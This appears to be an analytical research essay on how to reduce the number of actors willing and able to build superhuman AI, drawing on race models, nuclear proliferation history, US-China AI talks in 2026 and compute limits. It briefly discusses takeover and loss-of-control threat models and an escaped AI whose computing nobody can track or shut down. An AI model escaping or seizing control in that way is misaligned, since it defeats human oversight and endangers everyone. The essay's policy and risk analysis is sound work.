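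More than a thousand builders signed the letter, which asked for governments and companies to be able to slow down later if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, so the letter doesn't show that they changed their minds about building. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks leaving out a pause was deliberate and sensible, since people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is already time to act.

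The signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and worries that they could become excessive. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks humanity must slow down together to survive, but says "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

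Signers also risked little, since their employers approved. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

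In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies went on to train much more powerful systems. The request in the 2026 letter is more specific than the 2023 statement.

#### Leaving and staying

A resignation is stronger evidence than a signature that someone has become less willing to build AI. Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February and said he hoped to study poetry. In a public resignation letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI and other connected crises.

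Nobody seems to have counted how many people left AI companies in 2026 because of the danger, but the known cases are few compared with the number of people who signed the letter. Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Williams all signed and have spoken publicly about the risk while working for an AI company. Some of them do safety research, so it isn't clear that the world would be safer if they resigned. Signing also gives people a reason to stay, because a government may take a warning more seriously from current employees.

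Some people who leave one builder join another. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic later that month, and in 2026 he signed the letter as an Anthropic employee. His move may have improved safety research at Anthropic, but it did not reduce the number of people working at frontier companies.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company responded to the essay by promising to give up building superhuman AI even if the other continued, although both paused some of their work in 2026.

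### Willing to build, but willing to stop together

The signers' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose that a company has one rival and values the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers being better:

| | The rival slows down | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
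| **The company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **The company continues** | 4 | 1 |

The company gains by continuing, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had continued.

Education might change these values. A company that learned how easily it could lose control of its own AI would place less value on finishing first. Continuing alone might then be worth 2 instead of 4. If the company thought its rival would slow down with probability p, slowing down would be worth 3p on average, and continuing would be worth 2p + (1 − p). The company would therefore prefer to slow down if p were more than one half.

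If the company became more frightened, it would need less trust in its rival to slow down. Suppose continuing alone were worth only 1, and both companies continuing were worth 0.5. The company would then slow down if it thought its rival had more than a 20% chance of slowing down too.

So teaching people about the danger could matter even if none of them resigned. The definition of willingness used so far counts an engineer who would build dangerous AI today as willing, even if he would gladly accept a universal ban. Better information might leave the number of willing builders unchanged but increase the number who would support and obey such a ban. The letter fits this better than it fits a fall in the number of builders. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination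 may be necessary. That knowledge would raise p in the example.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow down. If a company needs all five of its rivals to slow down, and each independently has an 85% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only 44%. At those odds, the company in the first example would continue, even though it understood the danger and expected each rival to slow down.

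## Would political stability reduce the number of builders?

A company might find it easier to believe that a foreign rival would slow down if their governments trusted each other. Political stability could therefore reduce the danger without changing anyone's health, character or education. But "political stability" can mean either that a country avoids coups, civil wars and the collapse of its government, or that countries don't expect each other to attack or dominate them, and these two kinds of stability may have opposite effects. The United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly stable at home for most of the Cold War, yet they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons because they feared each other.

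### Terrorists in failing states

In *Incubators of Terror* (2008), the political scientist James Piazza compared 197 countries from 1973 to 2003. Countries with chronic state failures, such as civil wars and violent changes of regime, were more likely to host terrorist groups that attacked across borders and to suffer such attacks themselves.

Bridget Coggins found a narrower pattern in *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?* (2015), which covers 1999 to 2008. Countries at war or in political collapse had more terrorism, but most countries that were merely poor or badly run did not. Both studies may count some violence twice, since rebels in civil wars often use terrorism. Still, fewer civil wars would probably mean fewer terrorists.

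Hardly any of those terrorists could build superhuman AI. Even an ordinary terrorist group can find it hard to work in a collapsed state. *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* (2007), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, uses captured documents to describe al-Qaeda's efforts in Somalia in the early 1990s. Al-Qaeda's men struggled with bandits, quarrelling clans and the cost of moving supplies. Kenya suited them better because its government was weak but its roads, banks and telephones worked.

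An AI project would need much more than roads and telephones. Preventing state failure would have done nothing to stop Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult with the best scientists, because it came from Japan, one of the most stable countries in the world.

### What stability gives a builder

A frontier AI company spends billions of dollars on data centres before it knows whether they will be profitable. Investors are less willing to take that risk if the next government may seize the buildings or a civil war may cut off the electricity. Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti studied 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and found that political instability reduced investment. In *How does political instability affect economic growth?* (2013), Ari Aisen and Francisco José Veiga used data on up to 169 countries from 1960 to 2004. They found that one extra cabinet change a year lowered annual growth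 in income per person by about 2.4 percentage points, mostly by slowing productivity growth.

A weak economy can also bring down a government, which may explain part of the link between instability and weak economies. Aisen and Veiga used a statistical method meant to account for this, but no such method is entirely reliable across countries as different as Sweden and Sudan.

Researchers tend to leave when politics becomes dangerous, and they take their knowledge with them. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, and found that after 1933 American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. A country that drives out its AI researchers may therefore lose builders to another country, which may have more money and better computers.

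Stability at home probably increases the number of able actors for all these reasons, but it may make them less willing. A survey of Russian scientists comes unusually close to measuring this effect on willingness. The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. About a decade later, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Roughly 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists who had received Western research grants were less likely to say so.

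Considering a job is not the same as taking it, and few Russian scientists are known to have gone. The grants may also have reached people who already had better prospects at home. But the survey shows that a political collapse can leave many highly skilled people open to work they might otherwise refuse. Turmoil wouldn't have this effect in a country with no AI industry, but it might in the United States or China, where it could also make a powerful model easier to steal.

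Stable governments can also enforce laws. If countries ever agreed to ban dangerous AI, each would need inspectors whom companies could not bribe or ignore, and each would want to know that the others' future governments would keep the agreement. So the institutions that make a country a good place to build AI would also make it better at enforcing a ban, if its leaders wanted one.

People who want fewer builders of dangerous AI may not want to promote political stability, because a stable country can have a terrible government. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and its government has built nuclear weapons while much of the population went hungry.

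### A model of a race between enemies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how hostility could make AI developers less careful. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

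A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company may know its budget exactly and still not know how hard superhuman AI is to build. Every team then chooses the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s·e, since the winner's AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The team therefore gains ε·s·e/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and that victory is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting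 safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(e·n)

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(e·n)

If µ is at least e·n, skill matters so much that cutting corners isn't worthwhile, and every team takes full precautions.

Next, suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. It chooses

s = x/k, where k = e·n − e + 1

or full safety if x is greater than k. The most capable team always wins, and the risk is

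1 − µ·n/((n + 1)·k) if µ is less than k

k^n/((n + 1)·µ^n) otherwise

Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader needs only enough speed to discourage the second team, so its safety depends on its lead, Δ:

s = Δ/e

or full safety if Δ is greater than e. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so the risk is

1 − µ/(e·(n + 1)) if µ is less than e

and when µ is larger, the formula has an additional term, (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e·(n + 1)·µ^n).

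The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in the model. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case the reckless teams are the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

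The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If each team already knows its own, sharing that information can lower or raise the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, sharing lowers the risk between two teams from 56% to 42%. At higher values of µ, it can raise the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will hurry. Governments that want to build trust through openness therefore can't assume that every disclosure will make their developers more careful.

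The model suggests that peace would reduce the danger by lowering the enmity between teams, which makes them build more safely. The number of teams stays the same, but fewer of them build AI that counts as dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects. Sharing technology could increase the risk, though, if it allowed new teams to join. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so two teams with an enmity of 1 and four teams with an enmity of 0.5 both face a 50% risk.

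These percentages are no guide to the real risk, because nobody can measure e or µ. The model also leaves out honest mistakes, so teams without enmity never cause a disaster in the model.

A later model suggests that the length of the race matters too. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled developers who repeatedly chose between working safely and working fast, and who copied choices that had worked for others. When developers could achieve supremacy soon, those who ignored safety tended to win, which left society worse off. In a longer race, reckless developers had more time to suffer setbacks. In some conditions, society did better when developers took more risks, because the benefits came sooner and the likely harm was small. This result matters less for superhuman AI, where the possible harm includes extinction. But the model gives a reason to worry most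 about rivalry when leaders think the race is nearly over.

### Is it rational for a country to race?

Some American politicians and executives accept that a race is dangerous but say that their country must win it anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this view: that AGI is possible soon, that it would give whoever controls it enough power to dominate everyone else, that the country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that power, and that another country is already racing or is likely to start.

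If these assumptions hold, countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view with a table in which each of two countries gets 3 if neither races, and a country that races alone gets 4.

They first accept all four assumptions and argue that racing is still a mistake, because the winner would share in the damage. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list several: AI that takes over, a person or group that uses obedient AI to rule the world, a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society, and a gradual loss of human control. They also include preventive war. A country that believes its rival is about to gain the power to dominate it has a reason to attack first, so racing could destroy the peace that might have made everyone more careful.

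The numbers in their table show only the order of the outcomes, but they can illustrate the point. Suppose a country that races alone has a chance q of losing control of its AI and ending up with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4·(1 − q), which is less than 3 if q is more than 25%. A country that expected its rival to hold back would then prefer to hold back too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt the second and fourth assumptions. The first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the rest, and whether a rival races depends partly on what one's own country does. They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race. Their argument could therefore persuade a leader who is unsure of the rival's plans, but might not persuade one who thinks those plans are obvious.

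### What rival states did about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of whether rivalry makes states build dangerous technology. Around thirty states have at least explored building them, and ten have done so.

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way examined 154 countries between 1945 and 2000. They looked separately at whether states explored the option of nuclear weapons, seriously pursued them and acquired them. Threats from abroad, including long-running rivalries and frequent military disputes, made states more likely to seek nuclear weapons. States were less likely to seek them if a great power had promised to protect them or if they traded more with other countries.

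Economic development mattered too, since a very poor country couldn't afford a programme. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke distinguished between opportunity and willingness, which is nearly the same as the distinction between able and willing actors. They found that security fears and technical capacity helped to explain which states started programmes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, were less likely to start one. But states that don't want a bomb are also more likely to sign, so the treaty may not account for all of the difference.

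The kind of government also seems to matter. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictators, who control appointments and policy themselves, were substantially more likely than other regimes' leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. A dictator like this may see the bomb as protection against foreigners who want to remove him, and nobody around him can safely object. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found in *When Leaders Matter* (2015) that leaders who had once fought as rebels were also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A civil war could therefore affect a country's weapons policy decades later if one of its fighters came to power.

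Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya both wanted nuclear weapons, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes in *Unclear Physics* (2016) how their programmes failed. Libya in particular lacked the institutions to plan and staff such a large project. So bad government can make a state more willing to build a bomb but less able to, while good government may do the reverse.

There have been too few nuclear programmes for precise estimates. Mark Bell tested many of the proposed causes in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that they did little to help predict which states would seek the bomb. The link with rivalry is plausible and fits several well-known cases, such as India and Pakistan, but the statistics can't show how much less proliferation a more peaceful world would have had.

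#### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and both were developing nuclear technology that could have led to a bomb. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil's armed forces had a secret nuclear programme. Historians disagree about whether either government firmly decided to build a weapon.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved before either country became a democracy. The two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation in 1980. After civilians returned to power, the presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear plants. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test, and both countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes.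 A year later they created a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Both economies were in chaos during the final steps, with prices rising by more than 1,000% a year in 1989 and 1990. Domestic stability therefore doesn't explain why the programmes ended, though a shortage of money may have helped end them. Better relations, mutual inspection and civilian control over the armed forces fit the timing better, but the three came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

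#### Why AI is a harder case

Argentina and Brazil lost very little income when they gave up the option of building a bomb, because nuclear weapons earn nothing. An AI company, by contrast, can sell each more capable model to millions of customers. Governments also control nearly every nuclear weapons programme and can end one by ordering their own staff to stop. To end an AI programme, they would have to stop private companies from making money.

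The two countries also kept their nuclear power stations and continued enriching uranium for fuel. Inspectors can tell fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched it is. There is no equally simple test to tell a profitable AI model from a dangerous one, and a superhuman AI might be both.

The motives for building nuclear weapons and AI also differ. States have nuclear weapons mostly to threaten others, and peace removes a reason to do that. It wouldn't remove the hope of curing cancer or the wish to become rich, which lead people to build AI. Those builders could still be dangerous, because a superhuman AI might cause a catastrophe even if its builder had only good intentions, whereas a state knows roughly what a nuclear bomb will do and harms other people mainly by using it.

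### The United States and China in 2026

American officials appealed openly to rivalry in 2026. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was ahead on superhuman AI and "must stay ahead", according to *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times (Frudd, 2026). He argued that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence. In the model of the race, this is close to saying that e is 1.

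Chinese leaders and executives also rejected a slowdown, but the reasons they gave were mostly about development. After American executives called in September for slower progress, China's foreign ministry saw no reason for a pause, according to a Russian-language report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese developers could not yet see the risks that American developers reported and should build faster, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*. This is also an argument for catching up, since Chinese developers would have to become more advanced to see the danger themselves.

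A stronger version of Bessent's argument is that a longer lead would allow the leader to be safer, as it does in the model when everyone can see everyone's capability. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up. If the United States pulled further ahead, its companies could be more cautious. But they would have to use the lead for safety instead of speed, and the measures that lengthen it may increase hostility. If chip restrictions increased both the lead and enmity by 50%, the leader's safety, Δ/e, would not change.

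#### What the dialogue has produced

The Chinese and US governments held their first talks on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the agreement, which covers a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

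Bessent described the aims in more detail on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons with President Biden in 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone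 would check that the other was keeping the new promise.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Whether it took place is uncertain. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier* called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear.

A working channel would need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, similarly said at a forum in Hong Kong that the countries should align their definitions of an AI accident.

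The channel could prevent a crisis. If an AI agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating it as an attack. But nothing announced by December limits what either country may build. The dialogue makes a war over AI somewhat less likely, and it may help the two sides trust each other later. Argentina and Brazil began that way. There is no sign yet that the dialogue has made either country less willing to build superhuman AI.

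The meeting in Shenzhen also shows why friendliness between leaders is a poor measure of enmity in the model's sense. Two leaders can like each other and avoid war while each still thinks it would be a disaster if the other won. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the two men holding hands and briefly hugging. In the same week, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

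### Would companies race anyway?

American companies were competing to build advanced AI before the American or Chinese government treated it as a contest between nations. OpenAI began as a rival to Google, which is also American. Microsoft and Google did not need competition with China to make them hurry. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

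The model of the race can give a rough estimate of the effect peace might have. Suppose that there are four companies, two in each country, that µ is 1 and that nobody knows anyone's capability. Each company has an enmity of 0.5 towards its domestic rival, for commercial reasons, and of 1 towards each of its two foreign rivals. The average enmity is 0.83, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If peace reduced enmity towards foreign rivals to 0.5 as well, the risk would fall to 50%. But peace might also increase investment and trade in chips. If that brought two more companies into the race, the risk would rise again to 67%.

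These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the benefit of peace much larger or smaller. They also leave out what governments could do once they were less afraid. Companies often use foreign competition as an argument against regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI opposed some rules, such as those on copyrighted material, on the grounds that the rules would hurt the United States in its race with China. If voters and politicians stopped finding that argument convincing, governments might be more willing to restrain the companies, and a rule that applied to all of them would mean that no company had to slow down alone. Altman has said that OpenAI's recent slowdown put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors.

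Governments would still have other reasons to hesitate. According to Frudd, Trump said after the summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection has nothing to do with China, so a peaceful and prosperous country could raise it just as easily, and would probably have more value to lose.

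## Would social programmes work in time, and better than direct measures?

A more peaceful or better-educated world takes a long time to build. A child who starts school at six in 2027 will be 22 in 2043, about the age at which many engineers take their first job. If she runs an AI company, she will probably be older. Sam Altman was 30 when he co-founded OpenAI and Demis Hassabis was 34 when he co-founded DeepMind, ages she would reach in 2051 and 2055.

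Other programmes are quicker. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 finishes in 2031. The therapy course in Liberia took eight weeks, but a country that wanted to offer it nationwide would first have to train the therapists. When England expanded its talking therapies in 2008, it planned to train 3,600 therapists over three years. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's nuclear plants twelve years after settling their dispute over dams. Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, although they had been negotiating since 1958.

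Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. The AI Futures Project is at the early end. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead expected AI to take over the programming at AI companies around the end of this decade. In July 2026, the typical forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is at the late end. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

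None of these forecasts is exactly about superhuman AI, but they show how much the date matters. The table assumes that every programme starts in 2027 and works.

| Programme | First effect on builders | If superhuman AI comes in 2030 | In 2033 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course for current AI staff | 2027 | In time | In time | In time |
| National expansion of therapy | About 2030 | Too late for most | In time | In time |
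| Better university teaching | About 2031 | Too late | Reaches a few junior staff | In time |
| Reconciliation at Argentina and Brazil's pace | About 2039 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Better primary schools | About 2043 | Too late | Too late | Reaches engineers, but few founders |

If the early forecasts are right, the builders who matter are already adults, and most of them already work in the field. School reform could plausibly matter only if the panel's forecast is right, and that forecast implies roughly a 40% chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100. Someone who gave the panel's view one-third weight, and otherwise expected AGI much sooner, would put that chance at about 13%. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

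A slow programme could still influence later builders, but only if the first superhuman AI neither caused a catastrophe nor stopped anyone else from building another.

### Broad and targeted help

In his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguishes broad from targeted ways of improving the distant future. Broad ones, such as better education for talented young people, rely on indirect benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. Targeted ones, such as stopping an asteroid, aim at a particular effect. Measures such as teaching children to care about future generations fall in between.

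*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a site about doing the most good, distinguishes the number of paths through which a measure may work from the number of steps in each path. People often confuse the two. Promoting peace works through many paths, each with many steps. So does improving mental health care, education or political stability, which makes these measures useful in many situations but makes it very hard to check whether they have worked.

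Beckstead takes ordinary good works seriously because they make people more productive and so speed up development, which may change the risk of extinction. He illustrates this with invented numbers for the next century:

- a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers;
- a 1% chance that such a war leads to a major nuclear exchange;
- a 1% chance that the exchange ends humanity.

If developing one year faster made the war 1% less likely, the risk of extinction would fall by one in a hundred million. If humanity could expect ten billion more years if it avoided extinction, even that small reduction would be worth a hundred years of civilisation on average.

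Beckstead admits that a similar calculation could find a loss of a hundred years. He thinks only that the gains and losses are unlikely to cancel exactly. For AI, the loss is easy to imagine, because faster development also brings better chips and richer investors. He says nobody knows whether broad measures are best. In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, a talk from the same year, he treated the choice between preparing for specific challenges and improving humanity's general capacity as an open question.

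The usual argument for broad measures is historical. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about a telephone and wants people in the future to have good long-distance communication. He argues that sketching telephones would be a waste of time, and that becoming a teacher or opposing political and religious threats to science would be more useful. Beckstead's thesis tells the story in a discussion of infinitely good outcomes, but the EA Forum presents it as a general argument. The writer Gwern Branwen gives a darker version, in which an Englishman of 1500 decides to prevent the end of the world and spends his life studying the Devil.

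The telephone story depends on three conditions that Beckstead spells out: later generations will want the thing, they will be much better at producing it, and little can be done about it directly now. The last condition doesn't hold for superhuman AI, because the leading companies and the factories that make their chips can be identified and located. It is also doubtful that later generations will be able to do the work, since a catastrophe might leave none. Still, the Englishman felt sure he knew where the danger lay, and people who worry about AI could also be preparing for the wrong danger.

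#### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), answers that earlier centuries are a poor guide. Most of today's risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century, so there are now specific things to work on. According to the EA Forum, he also points out that broad measures already receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones.

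In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord guesses that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut the total risk over the next century by about a tenth. He calls better education a possible "security factor", something that lowers the risk indirectly. He also suggests that moral education may help explain why so few people have tried to do terrible things when nothing prevented them. But he warns that this way of thinking is dangerous, because people who care about extinction may drift into generic work that everybody already supports.

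A simple model shows why the existing spending matters. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a cause brings the same benefit, so that

benefit = k·ln S

where S is the amount already spent and k measures how useful the cause is. An extra dollar then adds about k/S. If education receives 10,000 times as much as work on controlling AI, an extra dollar for education does equal good only if education's k is 10,000 times as large.

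The best answer to Ord is that a better-educated or more peaceful society is safer from many dangers at once, including those nobody has thought of, while targeted work on AI does little about an engineered disease. But on Ord's own estimates, this advantage is modest. In *The Precipice*, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, including a guess for unforeseen dangers, and the risk from AI alone at about one in ten. If education cut every risk by the same proportion, its total benefit would be about 1.7 times its benefit from reducing AI risk alone. Even if some catastrophe were certain, the ratio could not exceed ten as long as the risk from AI stayed at one in ten.

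Education might cut the other risks by a much larger proportion than it cuts the risk from AI, in which case it would deserve more credit. The ratio of 10,000 also compares whole categories, so it doesn't reflect differences within them. For example, hardly anyone has worked on tests that could keep malevolent people out of power, though such tests would help against several risks. Ord's argument is strongest against adding a little money to something every government already funds, as most proposals for more schooling would do.

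Targeted work on AI risk is still small. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, estimates in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that thousands of people work full-time on measures like those he recommends, compared with more than 100,000 who are speeding AI up. That a measure is neglected doesn't make it good, and Todd says that any of his recommendations could easily make things worse.

### When the gas changed

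Many of the targeted proposals try to prevent harm by limiting access to the tools, an approach called means restriction. It doesn't require anyone to become kinder, healthier or wiser, and its most famous success was almost accidental.

In the early 1960s, British homes used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then switched to gas made from oil and later to natural gas, mainly because they were cheaper, and the carbon monoxide disappeared from the supply. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew described the results in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988).

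| England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides by domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 |
| Suicides by all other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 |

The total number of suicides fell by 35%, while suicide was becoming more common in most other European countries. If everyone had turned to another method, the total would have stayed about the same. Annual deaths by other methods rose by 324, about 14% of the fall in deaths from gas. Even if substitution caused that whole rise, most of the people who would have died by gas did not die by another method.

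Some researchers doubted that the gas explained the fall in suicides. One rival explanation was better mental health care, including new drugs for depression and the Samaritans, a volunteer helpline that grew quickly in the 1960s. Christopher Bagley reported in 1968 that suicide had fallen in towns with a Samaritans branch and risen in similar towns without one. But when Jennings, Barraclough and Moss repeated the comparison in 1978 with more careful matching, the difference disappeared. Better care also doesn't explain why the fall was almost entirely in deaths from gas.

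In *The Coal Gas Story* (1976), Norman Kreitman found that other methods became more common in some groups after the change, particularly among younger men. In the Netherlands, where gas had accounted for a smaller share of suicides, removing it brought no comparable fall in the total. Restricting one method seems to work best when many people use it and the alternatives are less convenient or less deadly.

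A suicidal crisis often passes, so an obstacle that lasts a few hours can save someone for good, but a company's plan to build superhuman AI lasts for years, and its staff will look for a way round any obstacle. On the other hand, suicidal people had other methods available, while nobody currently knows how to train a frontier model without huge numbers of specialised chips. Safer gas was also cheaper, so nobody had to give anything up, whereas a company that accepted limits on AI could lose enormous profits.

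### Limits on chips, licences and lawsuits

Computing power is the most promising target because so few companies supply it. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The largest data centres use about as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. Governments could forbid training runs above a certain size, require chip owners to register, or require chips that inspectors can monitor and switch off. Todd says such chips are technically possible, but that nobody can currently track or quickly shut down all the computing an escaped AI might be using.

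Better methods would erode a fixed limit. Suppose that a dangerous system needs F times as much computing as the law allows, and that developers learn to reach the same ability with b times less computing each year. They could build the system within the limit after

t = ln F / ln b

years.

| Computing needed today, compared with the limit | b = 3 | b = 10 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 9 months |
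| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |

These delays would be temporary, but much longer than the five weeks that society gains when one in ten willing actors stops and the number of able actors triples every year. A limit could also slow down b, because researchers need computing to test new methods. Governments could tighten the limit as methods improved, but each reduction would require them to monitor more universities and ordinary businesses.

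The table assumes that everyone obeys. A state that refused to join, or a company that smuggled chips, could continue at full speed. Nobody knows how much computing power superhuman AI would need, so a government might also set the limit too high to matter.

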